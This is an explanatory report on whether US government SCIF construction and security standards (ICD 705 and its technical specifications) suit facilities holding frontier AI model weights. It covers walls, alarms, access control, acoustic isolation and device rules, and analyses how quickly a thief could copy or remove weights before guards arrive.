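# Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility Standards as a Physical Baseline for Frontier Model Weights

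## What a SCIF is and why it is proposed for model weights

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, vault or whole building that the US government has accredited for some of its most restricted intelligence. That intelligence, sensitive compartmented information (SCI), is classified information about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and officials handle it only within formal access control systems. A security clearance on its own does not give access. Under ODNI's *Glossary of Security Terms and Definitions* (2008), a person must also go through a formal indoctrination and sign a non-disclosure agreement. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

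Most SCIFs look like ordinary workplaces. In the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), Isaac Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, describes offices, conference rooms and laboratories with unusual locks, heavy doors and no personal electronics. The total number of SCIFs is not public, but the Federation of American Scientists, in *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities*, guessed that there were thousands when the present rules came out. Fisher counts more than ten thousand secure areas in the private sector alone, though that figure includes rooms for less restricted classified work.

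Several authors now propose applying the same government requirements for SCIFs to buildings that hold the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### The rulebook

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), is at the top of a small family of documents. Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 26 May 2010. It is only a few pages long and sets out the basic rules. Anyone who processes, stores, uses or discusses SCI must do so in an accredited SCIF, and every SCIF must meet uniform physical and technical requirements. The room must be accredited before any SCI enters it.

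Two Intelligence Community Standards followed in September 2010. ICS 705-1, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), lists the threats a SCIF must guard against: revealing signals from equipment, people seeing or overhearing what they should not, and forced or covert entry. It treats the walls, windows, doors, ceiling and floor as one perimeter, which must hold intruders back and show visible evidence if one gets through. ICS 705-2, ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), covers how a SCIF gains accreditation and how agencies share the facility. The construction firm Adamo Security, in *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, dates the latest revision of ICS 705-2 to March 2022.

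The detail a builder needs is in the Tech Spec, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The center, part of ODNI, keeps updating the document. According to its change log, a 2012 revision allowed wallboard other than fire-resistant gypsum, and a 2021 revision added a chapter on allied officers who work inside American SCIFs.

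These documents replaced Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9, its manual, *Physical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2002), and three policy memoranda that had updated or modified them between 2005 and 2007. ODNI wanted uniform rules so that every agency would accept a SCIF that another agency had accredited without waivers, and so that agencies could share information more easily.

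The rules are changing again. ICD 705 had let older SCIFs keep operating under the requirements of their last accreditation, but in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told all of them to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, the Security Industry Association reports. The association was still describing that deadline in July 2026, but by then it had lost much of its force. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on 4 May 2026. Contractors had built those plans around the 2028 date. Version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec, from July 2021, remains in force, and the center has said that a revision is coming. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*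 (2026) record that an industry representative had expected a new ICS 705-1 in the first quarter of 2026. The requirements may therefore change before a company finishes a building designed to the current version.

### What a thief gains from model weights

Training an AI model consists of adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they concentrate so much expense in one object. A rival who steals them needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developers fixed before training, rather than the computing power, training data and algorithmic techniques needed to reproduce the model from scratch. The weights themselves may also reveal the architecture.

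Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, which makes stealing a finished model attractive. RAND illustrated the gap with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. Both models are now old, and the costs have changed. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions, which matters to the public if the model can help with something dangerous.

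A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Someone who steals model weights can run them immediately, or train them further for a new purpose, without doing any research. Over the long run a good research idea may still be worth more, since it carries over to later models.

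Ideas and weights also leak differently. A researcher can give away an idea in a conversation or on a visible screen, but a frontier model is too large to recite. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and RAND already put frontier models in the terabyte range in 2024. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this size makes weights unusually easy to defend, since a large transfer is harder to hide. The argument is persuasive for theft over a network, where a defender can watch or limit the flow of data, but weaker for theft by hand, because a portable drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. Doors, searches and rules about devices therefore matter for weights as they do for paper files.

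### Where the copies are

Weights are kept in many places. During training they are spread across the memory of a cluster of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, and the largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of these chips. The training software also regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not waste the whole run. Once the model is finished, the company loads copies onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, often in more than one data center. Researchers also need access to test, study and further train the model.

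RAND sorts the places that hold copies of the weights into five environments: training, research, the company's own internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation on another organization's premises. A thief needs only one copy, so strong protection around some copies does not help if another is less secure. RAND therefore asks companies to keep track of every copy on their networks, starting at the second of its five security levels.

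A sealed room is an awkward fit for commercial model weights because a company earns money from them by letting outsiders send questions to the machine that holds them and receive answers. Customers expect the model to be available online at all hours, which RAND counts among the hard constraints on isolating it. An intelligence report, by contrast, can stay in a SCIF for its whole life and still be useful to the people cleared to read it.

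### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate uses a scale from the same RAND report. Each security level (SL) corresponds to an operational capacity (OC), a class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can.

| Level | Attacker class | Who falls into it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and skilled ones making wholly untargeted attacks |
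| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
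| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper rows of the table are therefore based on informed judgment, not test results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless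 kept the five-level scheme in 2026 and extended it to research ideas.

A single line in the SL5 benchmark links model weights to SCIFs by calling for protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret/SCI. ICD 705 requires all SCI to be handled in accredited SCIFs, so a planner who takes that line literally would apply the SCIF rules. These rules are also attractive because they already exist. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers, and adapting a government rulebook is quicker than writing a new standard. The SL5 Task Force took this approach in its draft SL5 Standard of 2026, which borrows part of ICD 705.

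### Accreditation, computers and baselines

Talk of "putting the weights in a SCIF" tends to blur some differences that matter for what a company would actually get.

A SCIF is accredited by definition. A SCIF-grade building meets the physical and technical requirements, but nobody other than its owner need have checked or approved it. An AI company whose weights the government has not classified holds no SCI, and under ODNI's ICS 705-1, planning for a SCIF must begin with a sponsoring official. Without a sponsor, the company can build only a SCIF-grade facility. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to sell structures "built to SCIF standards" may not be accurate. Even good construction may not be enough for accreditation. When the owner of a special access program facility, a similar kind of secure government space, asks for SCIF accreditation,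 the official may decline if the construction paperwork is incomplete.

ICD 705 is also a standard for facilities rather than information systems. The SCIF rules cover some electronics, chiefly phones, wireless devices and equipment that might give off revealing signals, but the security of the classified computers inside the room falls under other authorities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gives the cybersecurity of national security systems its own chain of responsibility, with a National Manager who issues emergency directives and sets minimum requirements for cryptography. For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency authorizes classified computer systems, and that authorization is separate from the approval of the rooms that house them. The agency reported about 4,550 active systems in March 2026, according to the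 Information Security Oversight Office. An AI company could therefore meet every requirement for walls and alarms in the Tech Spec and still run badly configured servers.

The SCIF rules are a baseline that every site must meet, while a complete defense depends on the enemies a particular site faces. Under the Tech Spec, the accrediting official, who approves a SCIF for the government, and the site's security manager must assess threats and vulnerabilities for each project. They may then add measures where the risk is high, or meet a requirement by another approved method where the standard one is impractical. RAND likewise describes its own benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and cautions that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. Its SL5 benchmark includes SCI-level protection along with a completely isolated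 network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware, tight limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security.

The SCIF rules were written for intelligence officers who read reports and discuss them behind closed doors. It is unclear whether the same rules suit model weights, which are files held on thousands of accelerators.

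## How the walls, alarms and locks work

The physical rules for a SCIF follow the same logic as ordinary burglary protection. Walls and locked doors slow an intruder, sensors raise the alarm, and guards must arrive within a set number of minutes. These measures depend on one another, so a strong wall helps very little if nobody notices an intruder cutting through it, and an instant alarm does not help much when the guards are half an hour away. Four chapters of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec cover the details of risk management, construction, alarms and access control.

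Version 1.5.1 appears to be the latest public version. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued version 1.5 in March 2020, and version 1.5.1 added little besides the chapter on allied officers, so the rules described here date from March 2020 or earlier. However, *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law-firm alert for landlords and contractors, describes a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that requires radio shielding in the walls and stricter technology for access control. Version 1.5.1 is the better guide because neither the Security Industry Association nor Cushman & Wakefield reports such a change.

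### Storage categories

How strong a SCIF's walls must be depends largely on where sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is kept after staff leave. With closed storage, staff lock all SCI in safes approved by the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency. With open storage, they can leave it on desks, shelves or computers. A continuous operation has staff inside around the clock. In a secure working area, staff can read, discuss or process SCI but never store it, so the last people out must take it to a safe elsewhere or destroy it. A temporary secure working area, used for less than 40 hours a month, needs no special construction.

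The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a design manual for military building projects, gives the minimum wall for each category. The response times come from the Tech Spec, which takes them from the federal rules for Top Secret information.

| Category (inside the United States) | Minimum wall | Guards must respond within |
|---|---|---|
| Open storage without security in depth | Wall B (expanded metal) or Wall C (plywood) | 5 minutes |
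| Open storage with security in depth | Wall A (standard) | 15 minutes |
| Closed storage | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Secure working area | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Continuous operation | Wall A | No separate figure |

If nobody discusses SCI in a closed-storage room, the Tech Spec drops the forced-entry and acoustic requirements, presumably because an intruder would still have to open the safe. An AI company could therefore meet the closed-storage rules with walls that would hardly slow a burglar. Such walls are reasonable around a safe full of backup drives, but not around equipment that stands in the open.

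Defense contractors also use "open storage area" to mean a room that holds ordinary classified material rather than SCI. The Security Industry Association calls these rooms the most common type of secure workspace. Contractors have been able to approve them without government sign-off since January 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A government accrediting official must still approve a SCIF.

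### Walls and vaults

Wall A is similar to a good office partition. It has three layers of gypsum wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, one on the outside and two on the inside. The boards hang on metal or wooden studs 16 inches apart, with sound-absorbing material in the cavity and sealant along the top and bottom. Much of this is there to keep speech from being overheard, and none of it would delay a person with a saw for long.

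Wall B has the same three layers plus a steel mesh with three-quarter-inch openings, attached to the inner side of the studs. Builders weld the mesh every six inches along each stud and at the floor and ceiling, or use hardened screws with one-inch washers. Wall C has two layers of wallboard on the outside. Inside, builders glue and screw plywood at least half an inch thick to the studs and cover it with one layer of wallboard. If the project needs radio shielding, they put foil between the plywood and the wallboard. The Department of Defense warns that plywood must be fire-retardant in any building that the fire code requires to be noncombustible, so the mesh may be simpler for a large site.

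Each wall must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any raised floor or false ceiling, and builders must finish and paint the whole surface. An inspector can more easily spot a patched hole on an evenly painted wall. ODNI's ICS 705-1 forbids anchoring wall supports to a raised floor or false ceiling. The Department of Defense also asks designers to keep the space above the ceiling clear enough for later inspections. Floors and ceilings must resist entry as well as the walls do, since an intruder may come from the story above.

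The Tech Spec's wall drawings are suggestions. An owner can keep an existing wall of brick, concrete or cinderblock if it is as strong as the standard requires. An agency needs a waiver to exceed the standard, even when the risk justifies a stronger wall, though the Department of Defense does not expect one where a wall needs heavier studs for structural reasons. A private company with no SCI can build whatever it likes, so it can treat the government's wall as a minimum and exceed it without a waiver.

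The strongest option is a vault. Its walls, floor and ceiling are at least eight inches of reinforced concrete, with five-eighths-inch steel rods every six inches in both directions. If the building cannot accommodate a concrete vault, builders can use quarter-inch plates of high-strength steel with continuous welds or buy a GSA-approved modular vault. Inside the United States, no storage category requires a vault. In overseas locations with the highest technical threat, officials should avoid open storage, and if they allow it, the SCI must be in a vault.

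### Doors, windows and ducts

A SCIF has one primary door, with a deadbolt and a combination lock that meet federal specifications and an access-control device for daytime use. An accrediting official can approve alternatives to many Tech Spec requirements, but cannot accept an untested lock in place of the tested model. Secondary doors need the official's approval. Emergency exits cannot be opened from outside, stay on alarm at all hours and set off a local sounder when someone opens them.

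Every perimeter door must close by itself. If its hinge pins are on the outside, an intruder must not be able to take the door off by removing them. Steel doors are 1¾ inches thick, with faces of at least 18-gauge steel (about a twentieth of an inch) and heavier steel around the lock and hinges. Wooden doors need a solid core of the same thickness. Staff may not use a vault door to control daily access, so a vault in regular use needs another controlled door in front of it.

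Designers should avoid windows where they can, especially on the ground floor. Any windows must be permanently closed. A window less than 18 feet above the ground, a roof or a platform that someone could stand on must have an alarm and resist forced entry as well as the wall does.

Ducts and vents need protection if the opening is larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper. Builders can weld half-inch steel bars across the opening at six-inch intervals or fix one of several kinds of steel mesh over it. No bars are needed if the opening is less than six inches in one direction. A hatch in the duct lets inspectors check that the bars are intact. The requirement affects only a few air vents in an office, but it matters much more in a hall full of chips that need cooling.

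### Security in depth

An owner can use lighter walls and a slower guard response if other barriers surround the SCIF. The government calls these barriers security in depth. The SCIF qualifies if it is on a military base or a similar compound with its own response force, or in a building with separate controls on its entrances, elevators and stairs. It also qualifies if it is surrounded by alarmed offices or by a fence with controlled gates. One of these is enough, but the accrediting official must approve any relaxation and may accept other arrangements. Security in depth is compulsory outside the United States.

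For an open-storage SCIF, the concession lets the owner build Wall A instead of Wall B or C and raises the time limit for guards from five minutes to fifteen. ODNI justifies this by the higher probability of detecting intruders before they get into the SCIF. Earlier detection lets the guards set out sooner, so the wall does not need to hold for as long.

Whether it is safe to give guards three times as long to arrive depends on the outer layer. Alarmed offices around the SCIF detect an intruder early. But the Tech Spec does not require sensors on the fence, so someone who climbs it at night could reach Wall A unnoticed, and the guards would still have the longer time to respond. The Department of Defense gives better advice on layout, telling designers to surround the SCIF with areas that already have access control and to make people pass through the next most secure area to reach it.

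### Alarms

Alarm sensors must protect a SCIF whenever nobody is inside. The system must meet the Extent 3 installation requirements of UL 2050, the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) standard for alarms that protect classified material. ODNI requires contractors to hold a current UL certificate, while systems that only the government uses must meet the standard but don't need to be certified.

An AI company might have trouble obtaining UL 2050, which the Department of Defense says is available only to organizations that can show relevant involvement in national industrial security. A lab without classified contracts would probably have to work from UL 681, a burglar-alarm standard that UL 2050 applies, or find a government sponsor. It could copy the public wall drawings but could not easily show that its alarm meets UL 2050.

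Each perimeter door has a high-security magnetic switch and a motion sensor. The switch must raise the alarm before the door has opened by more than its own thickness, which is 1¾ inches for a standard door. According to the Department of Defense, the other motion sensors inside need to cover the places where the assets are and the paths to them, but not every corner.

To test the motion sensors, a technician takes four steps at one step a second, stops for three to five seconds, and takes four more. Each set of four steps covers about ten feet and counts as one trial. The technician repeats the trials throughout the SCIF and from different directions, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four consecutive trials. A sensor can miss a quarter of ten-foot walks and still pass. If those misses were independent, an intruder who walked twenty feet would escape detection one time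 in 16, and one who walked forty feet one time in 256. Real misses are more likely to cluster in blind spots, which helps an intruder who knows the room. The test doesn't include slower movement, such as crawling. Owners must test their alarm systems twice a year.

The Tech Spec allows one false alarm every 30 days in each separately controlled part of the system. If there are more, the owner must investigate the cause and fix it. The limit presumably exists because guards respond more slowly when false alarms are frequent.

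Several rules cover alarm system failures and tampering. The system must have 24 hours of backup power from batteries, generators or both. A failed sensor or an open equipment cover sets off a continuous alarm. Only cleared staff may reset the system after an alarm, and only once they have inspected the SCIF. If a fault leaves the SCIF without essential monitoring, cleared staff must stay inside until the system works again, or guards must watch the outside continuously. A technician must start repairs within four hours.

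The alarm's control unit must be inside the SCIF, and its signals to the monitoring station must travel over encrypted lines. An owner may run the alarm over an ordinary office network if the software is on a computer that is kept in a locked room only cleared staff can enter and is isolated from other traffic by firewalls or similar means. If anyone can reprogram the alarm remotely, the owner must also monitor the network continuously. These rules matter for an AI lab whose most capable enemies are hackers, because they could silence the alarm before a burglary if they gained control of it.

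Cameras have a smaller role in a SCIF than in a commercial data center. The Department of Defense bars them from inside a SCIF and allows one outside the primary entrance. A camera would be a risk in a room full of classified papers and screens, but a company whose room contains only servers has less reason to copy the ban.

Guards must treat every alarm as a break-in until someone shows otherwise. When they arrive, they secure the SCIF as far as a written agreement permits and wait for a person with SCI access, who inspects the interior and looks for the cause. That person has up to 60 minutes to get there unless the accrediting official has approved a different time. The five- or fifteen-minute response time in the rules covers only the guards' arrival, so a full search of the interior may come much later.

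### What a thief could take before the guards arrive

The only figure for how long a wall should last is in the Tech Spec's chapter on overseas SCIFs, where the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires five minutes of protection against forced entry and refers builders to Walls B and C. If the same walls also last five minutes in the United States, a five-minute response is fast enough only if the alarm sounds when the intruder starts cutting. The required sensors are on the doors and inside the room, so an intruder who comes through the wall may not trigger any of them until the hole is large enough to enter, and by then the five minutes have passed.

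Let *D* be the number of minutes the wall delays a thief and *R* the number of minutes the guards take to respond. The thief has *R* − *D* minutes inside if the alarm sounds at the first cut, but *R* minutes if it sounds only on entry.

| When the alarm sounds | Time inside with a 5-minute response | Time inside with a 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| At the first cut into a five-minute wall | None | 10 minutes |
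| Once the thief is inside | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The relaxed form of open storage, with Wall A and a 15-minute response, gives less protection than the upper row indicates. The Tech Spec lists no delay time for Wall A. If the wall lasts less than five minutes, the thief has 10 to 15 minutes inside even when an outer sensor detects the first cut. An alarm further out, such as on the approach to the building, would shorten that time.

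Suppose a thief who can already log in to the server copies a two-terabyte model, the size of one with a trillion weights, to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second. The copy takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The thief has 15 percent of the file after five minutes and 45 percent after fifteen. Part of a weight file is not a working model, so under these assumptions even a fifteen-minute guard response is fast enough. At four gigabytes per second, the copy takes a little over eight minutes, and only the five-minute response is fast enough.

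A thief could also take the model without copying it, because a technician can pull the storage drives out of most servers by hand. Suppose that one drive holds the whole model, and that a well-informed thief needs three minutes to find it, remove it and leave the building. Guards who arrive five minutes after the thief enters would be two minutes late. Better walls and alarms make this theft harder, but its outcome depends mostly on whether anyone can read the drive elsewhere. If the company encrypts its drives and keeps the keys in separate hardware, or spreads each copy over many drives, a single stolen drive is of little use to the thief.

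An owner can also get more protection from the same walls by putting sensors in front of them. If the rooms around the SCIF are alarmed, the alarm starts before an intruder reaches the wall, so the guards can respond during the five minutes it takes to break through Wall B or C. Alarmed rooms are an accepted form of security in depth, so the rules would let the owner switch to Wall A but wouldn't require it. A locked cage or vault around the storage racks, in view of the motion sensors, would have a similar effect, because the thief would have to break it open after the alarm had started.

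SCIF rules also emphasize visible evidence of a break-in. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft can warn a source or change a plan, but a company that learns its model weights were stolen can do much less, because the thief can still run the model.

### Entry during the day

While people are working inside, most of the alarm is off and the entrance is the main barrier. The Tech Spec's ideal is a cleared person at the door who recognizes everyone by sight. Where that is impractical, an automated system must check two of three identifiers: a badge, a PIN of at least four random digits, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint or iris. The minimum at Department of Defense sites is a card reader with a keypad. For small sites with one entrance, the accrediting official may approve a simple mechanical or electronic combination device.

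An automated access control system must not be used to secure an empty SCIF. The last person out must set the alarm and lock the combination lock. The system's wiring and electronics must be accessible only from inside the SCIF, and card readers on the outer wall must resist tampering. The system's administrators need SCI access. When an employee leaves or changes jobs, the administrators must remove that person's access and keep the record for two years.

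The probability that the system admits an unauthorized person must be no more than 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it rejects an authorized person no more than 1 in 1,000. A stricter fingerprint match makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

At a site with 2,000 entries a day, a system exactly at the limit for wrongful refusals would turn away about two authorized people daily, or 730 a year. Someone has to deal with each refusal, and a guard used to faulty readings may wave through a person who should not be there. The limit for wrongful admissions, 1 in 10,000, applies only to attempts by unauthorized people. If all 2,000 entries are by authorized staff, the expected number of intruders is zero, not the one every five days that dividing 2,000 by 10,000 would suggest. If one outsider tried the door every day for a year, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded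 would be about 3.6 percent.

These figures describe chance errors, which a serious thief would avoid relying on. Someone with a stolen badge who guesses a random four-digit PIN succeeds one time in 10,000, the maximum the rule allows, but someone who has watched the owner type the PIN succeeds every time. The error rates also don't account for someone who follows an employee through an open door. To prevent this, the Tech Spec requires staff to check the authorization of anyone they let in, while the draft SL5 Standard adds entrance vestibules and two-person rules. The evidence for the error rates is also thin, because manufacturers certify in writing that their products meet the limits and the chapter on access control contains no on-site test like the walking test for motion sensors.

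### Which category fits a running weight server?

A server that answers users' requests has to stay powered, cooled and connected, so staff cannot lock it in a safe at night. Closed storage therefore suits backup drives but not the live copy of the weights. A secure working area is also unsuitable, because staff would have to remove the weights whenever they left the room.

Continuous operation requires only Wall A, but the Department of Defense defines it as a facility that is both staffed and operated at all hours. A hall whose servers run day and night would not qualify if technicians visit only when a part fails. A hall with technicians inside around the clock might qualify, but a few technicians cannot watch every aisle. The alarm can help, since the Tech Spec requires a control unit that can leave some sensors armed while others are off. Overseas, a continuous operation must also have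 enough safes or vault space to hold all its SCI, which would be impractical for a large cluster of servers outside a vault.

Open storage is the best fit for model weights because the Department of Defense's definition covers information stored or processed without a safe, and a server running in an empty room does both. Without security in depth, the owner needs Wall B or C and a five-minute response. A data center with a fence and controlled gates could qualify for Wall A and a 15-minute response, but the speed at which weights could be stolen is a reason not to accept that relaxation. The sensible version of the standard for model weights is Wall B or C inside an alarmed space, with guards who can arrive in five minutes.

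Only part of the building has to meet that level, because the rules allow a compartmented area, which is a separately controlled room within a SCIF. If the surrounding SCIF is accredited only for closed storage, an inner room for open storage must have walls built to the open-storage standard. An AI company could similarly build stronger walls around the machines that hold the weights and keep ordinary walls around its offices. This works for a modest group of inference servers or a store of finished models. But during a large training run, the weights are spread across much of the cluster, so the stronger walls would have to enclose nearly the entire hall.

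## Conversations, phones and hidden devices

The walls of a SCIF must also keep conversations from being heard outside. Three chapters of the Tech Spec cover what people say in a SCIF, what they carry into it, and which telephones and other equipment could pick up their voices. Apart from the limits on portable storage, these rules do little to protect model weights. They matter more for the research ideas, passwords and plans that an AI lab's staff discuss every day.

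### How much sound a wall must stop

Builders rate walls by sound transmission class (STC), a single number that summarizes how many decibels of airborne sound a wall blocks. A laboratory plays noise on one side of a sample wall and measures the loss at sixteen frequencies between 125 and 4,000 hertz, which covers most of the speech range. Engineers fit a standard curve to the results and take its value at 500 hertz as the rating. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, a loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the sound power, and a loss of 45 leaves about one part in 32,000.

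The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets two grades.

| Grade | Minimum rating | Where it applies | What someone outside hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | STC 45 | The whole perimeter of the SCIF | Loud speech faintly, but not the words |
| Sound Group 4 | STC 50 | Conference centers, video-call rooms and other places with amplified speech | Very loud sounds, such as brass music, faintly or not at all |

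Suppose people in a room speak loudly, at 75 decibels. Through a wall rated STC 45, roughly 75 − 45 = 30 decibels reach the next office. If the background noise there is 40 decibels, a passer-by might notice a voice but would not follow the conversation. At night, with the ventilation off, the background might drop to 25 decibels, which is quieter than the speech, and someone standing at the wall could probably catch some of it. A wall rated STC 50 would reduce the speech to 25 decibels, the same level as the night-time background.

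The subtraction is only approximate, because walls usually block high frequencies better than low ones, and the level outside also depends on the size of the wall and the furnishings of the next room. But it shows a gap in the rule, because the acoustic chapter sets no background noise level. A wall that is good enough by day may therefore be inadequate at night, when it is quieter.

An instrument test takes place in the finished room with all the doors closed. A technician puts a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor, plays sound in the range of speech, and measures the sound at many points along the walls, doors, windows and air returns. The technician can instead use the Noise Isolation Class, which rates the difference in sound level between the two rooms. The limits are then five points lower, at 40 and 45, presumably because sound in a real building also gets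 around a wall through ducts and gaps. The accrediting official may also approve a test without instruments, although its result would depend on the listener's hearing and how noisy the building was that day.

If the room fails, the owner can add denser materials or keep people without SCI access far enough away, for example with a fence. The owner can also use sound masking, which adds noise along the paths that speech could take out of the room. Installers put speakers or vibrating devices on or near doors, windows, ducts and shared walls. They listen from outside, turn up the volume until they cannot make out the conversation, and fix it at that setting. In the night-time example, raising the noise outside from 25 to 40 decibels would put loud speech 10 decibels below the noise again. The masking equipment could become a listening device, so it must not contain a radio receiver, and the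 owner must disable any recording function.

### Searches for hidden devices

The standards in the acoustic chapter protect against accidental overhearing but are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception of audio emanations." A sensitive microphone fixed to the outside of a wall can pick up sound too faint for the ear, and a recorder inside the room picks up speech at full volume, however well the walls block sound.

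The government deals with deliberate eavesdropping mainly through technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), which are searches for hidden devices and for weaknesses that would let someone listen in. A separate directive, ICD 702, governs these searches. Search teams inspect furniture and fittings by hand and scan for radio signals. They can also use a nonlinear junction detector, which sends out a radio signal and picks up the harmonics that electronic components return, even from a recorder that is switched off. The detector is less useful around a television or computer, which returns the same kind of signal, so someone still has to look behind the equipment.

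A search can find only what is in the room that day. If a team searches once a year, a device planted at a random time will be in place for an average of six months before the next search. A device that stores its recordings gives the defender more time, because the eavesdropper has to come back for them. One that transmits can leak conversations on the first day, though its signal makes it easier to find.

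### What people may carry in

The Tech Spec sorts portable electronics by what they can do. Low-risk devices, such as calculators and receive-only radios, neither record nor transmit, and the accrediting official can admit them without further measures. Medium-risk devices, such as tablets and voice-only cell phones, can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable that function. Smartphones, cameras, audio recorders and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are high-risk.

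Inside the United States, a medium- or high-risk device may enter only after the owner has reduced the risk to low. For high-risk devices, the official may approve government- or contractor-owned equipment that staff need for official business. Users must agree that the government may seize and examine an approved device. Medical devices go through a separate review that takes disability law into account. A device that has been left unattended abroad may not enter a SCIF again. Each agency head decides for that agency's SCIFs, so permission to carry a device into one agency's SCIF does not extend to another's.

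The same chapter restricts memory sticks, other data storage and devices with USB connections. These rules bear directly on model weights, because a thief who copies a model by hand needs something to copy it onto. But a data center cannot ban storage devices outright, because technicians have to replace failed drives. It would have to record each drive's serial number and account for every drive that enters or leaves. The Tech Spec suggests registering serial numbers but does not require it.

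Electronic detectors for phones and other transmitters are also optional. They would miss a recorder or a storage drive that sends no signal. Unless the owner also searches people and bags, the ban on such devices depends on staff obeying it.

### Telephones and other equipment that can listen

An ordinary desk phone has a microphone and a wire that leaves the building, and with some designs or faults, sound from the room can travel down the wire even when the phone is hung up. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells officials to presume that any unapproved type of phone has this weakness until a TSCM team or an authorized laboratory shows otherwise. Owners can buy approved phones or isolate their phones from the outside line with a specially configured switch, which they must guard as strictly as the SCIF itself. They may not use speakerphones on unclassified lines without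 an exception, since an open microphone could pick up a classified conversation across the room.

Similar rules cover other equipment. Staff must disconnect unclassified video-conference cameras when not in use, and a visible light must show when a camera is recording or transmitting. A fire-alarm loudspeaker can work as a crude microphone, so if safety rules require one that is wired to equipment outside the SCIF, its line must have an amplifier that carries sound into the room. Owners must also label every telecommunications cable that enters the SCIF and remove unused wires, or strip and ground those they cannot remove. Otherwise, a forgotten wire could carry sound out of the room unnoticed.

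An AI lab's offices would need many changes to meet these rules because their meeting rooms commonly have laptops, video screens and conference microphones. The server hall would need fewer changes because technicians have little reason to discuss research there.

### What an eavesdropper could learn

Speech is too slow to leak a large model's weights, since reading out a trillion of them at one number a second would take more than 31,000 years. But a research idea may take only five minutes to explain, a password a few seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key about a minute. Overheard passwords and keys also put the weights at risk, because a key can unlock a stolen drive. A company can avoid this by keeping its keys in separate hardware, so that nobody has one to say aloud.

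Ideas are harder to contain than weights because researchers have to share them to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can gather its weights on guarded servers, while its algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper) are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. These insights can be valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who overheard the right meeting might therefore save months of work.

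The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures highly feasible for all five of RAND's attacker classes. Staff also give ideas away by accident in casual conversation or conference talks, and soundproof walls cannot prevent this when the speaker is outside them. The RAND report therefore makes compartmentalization its central principle, so that fewer people know all of a valuable method. At its two highest security levels, it adds isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

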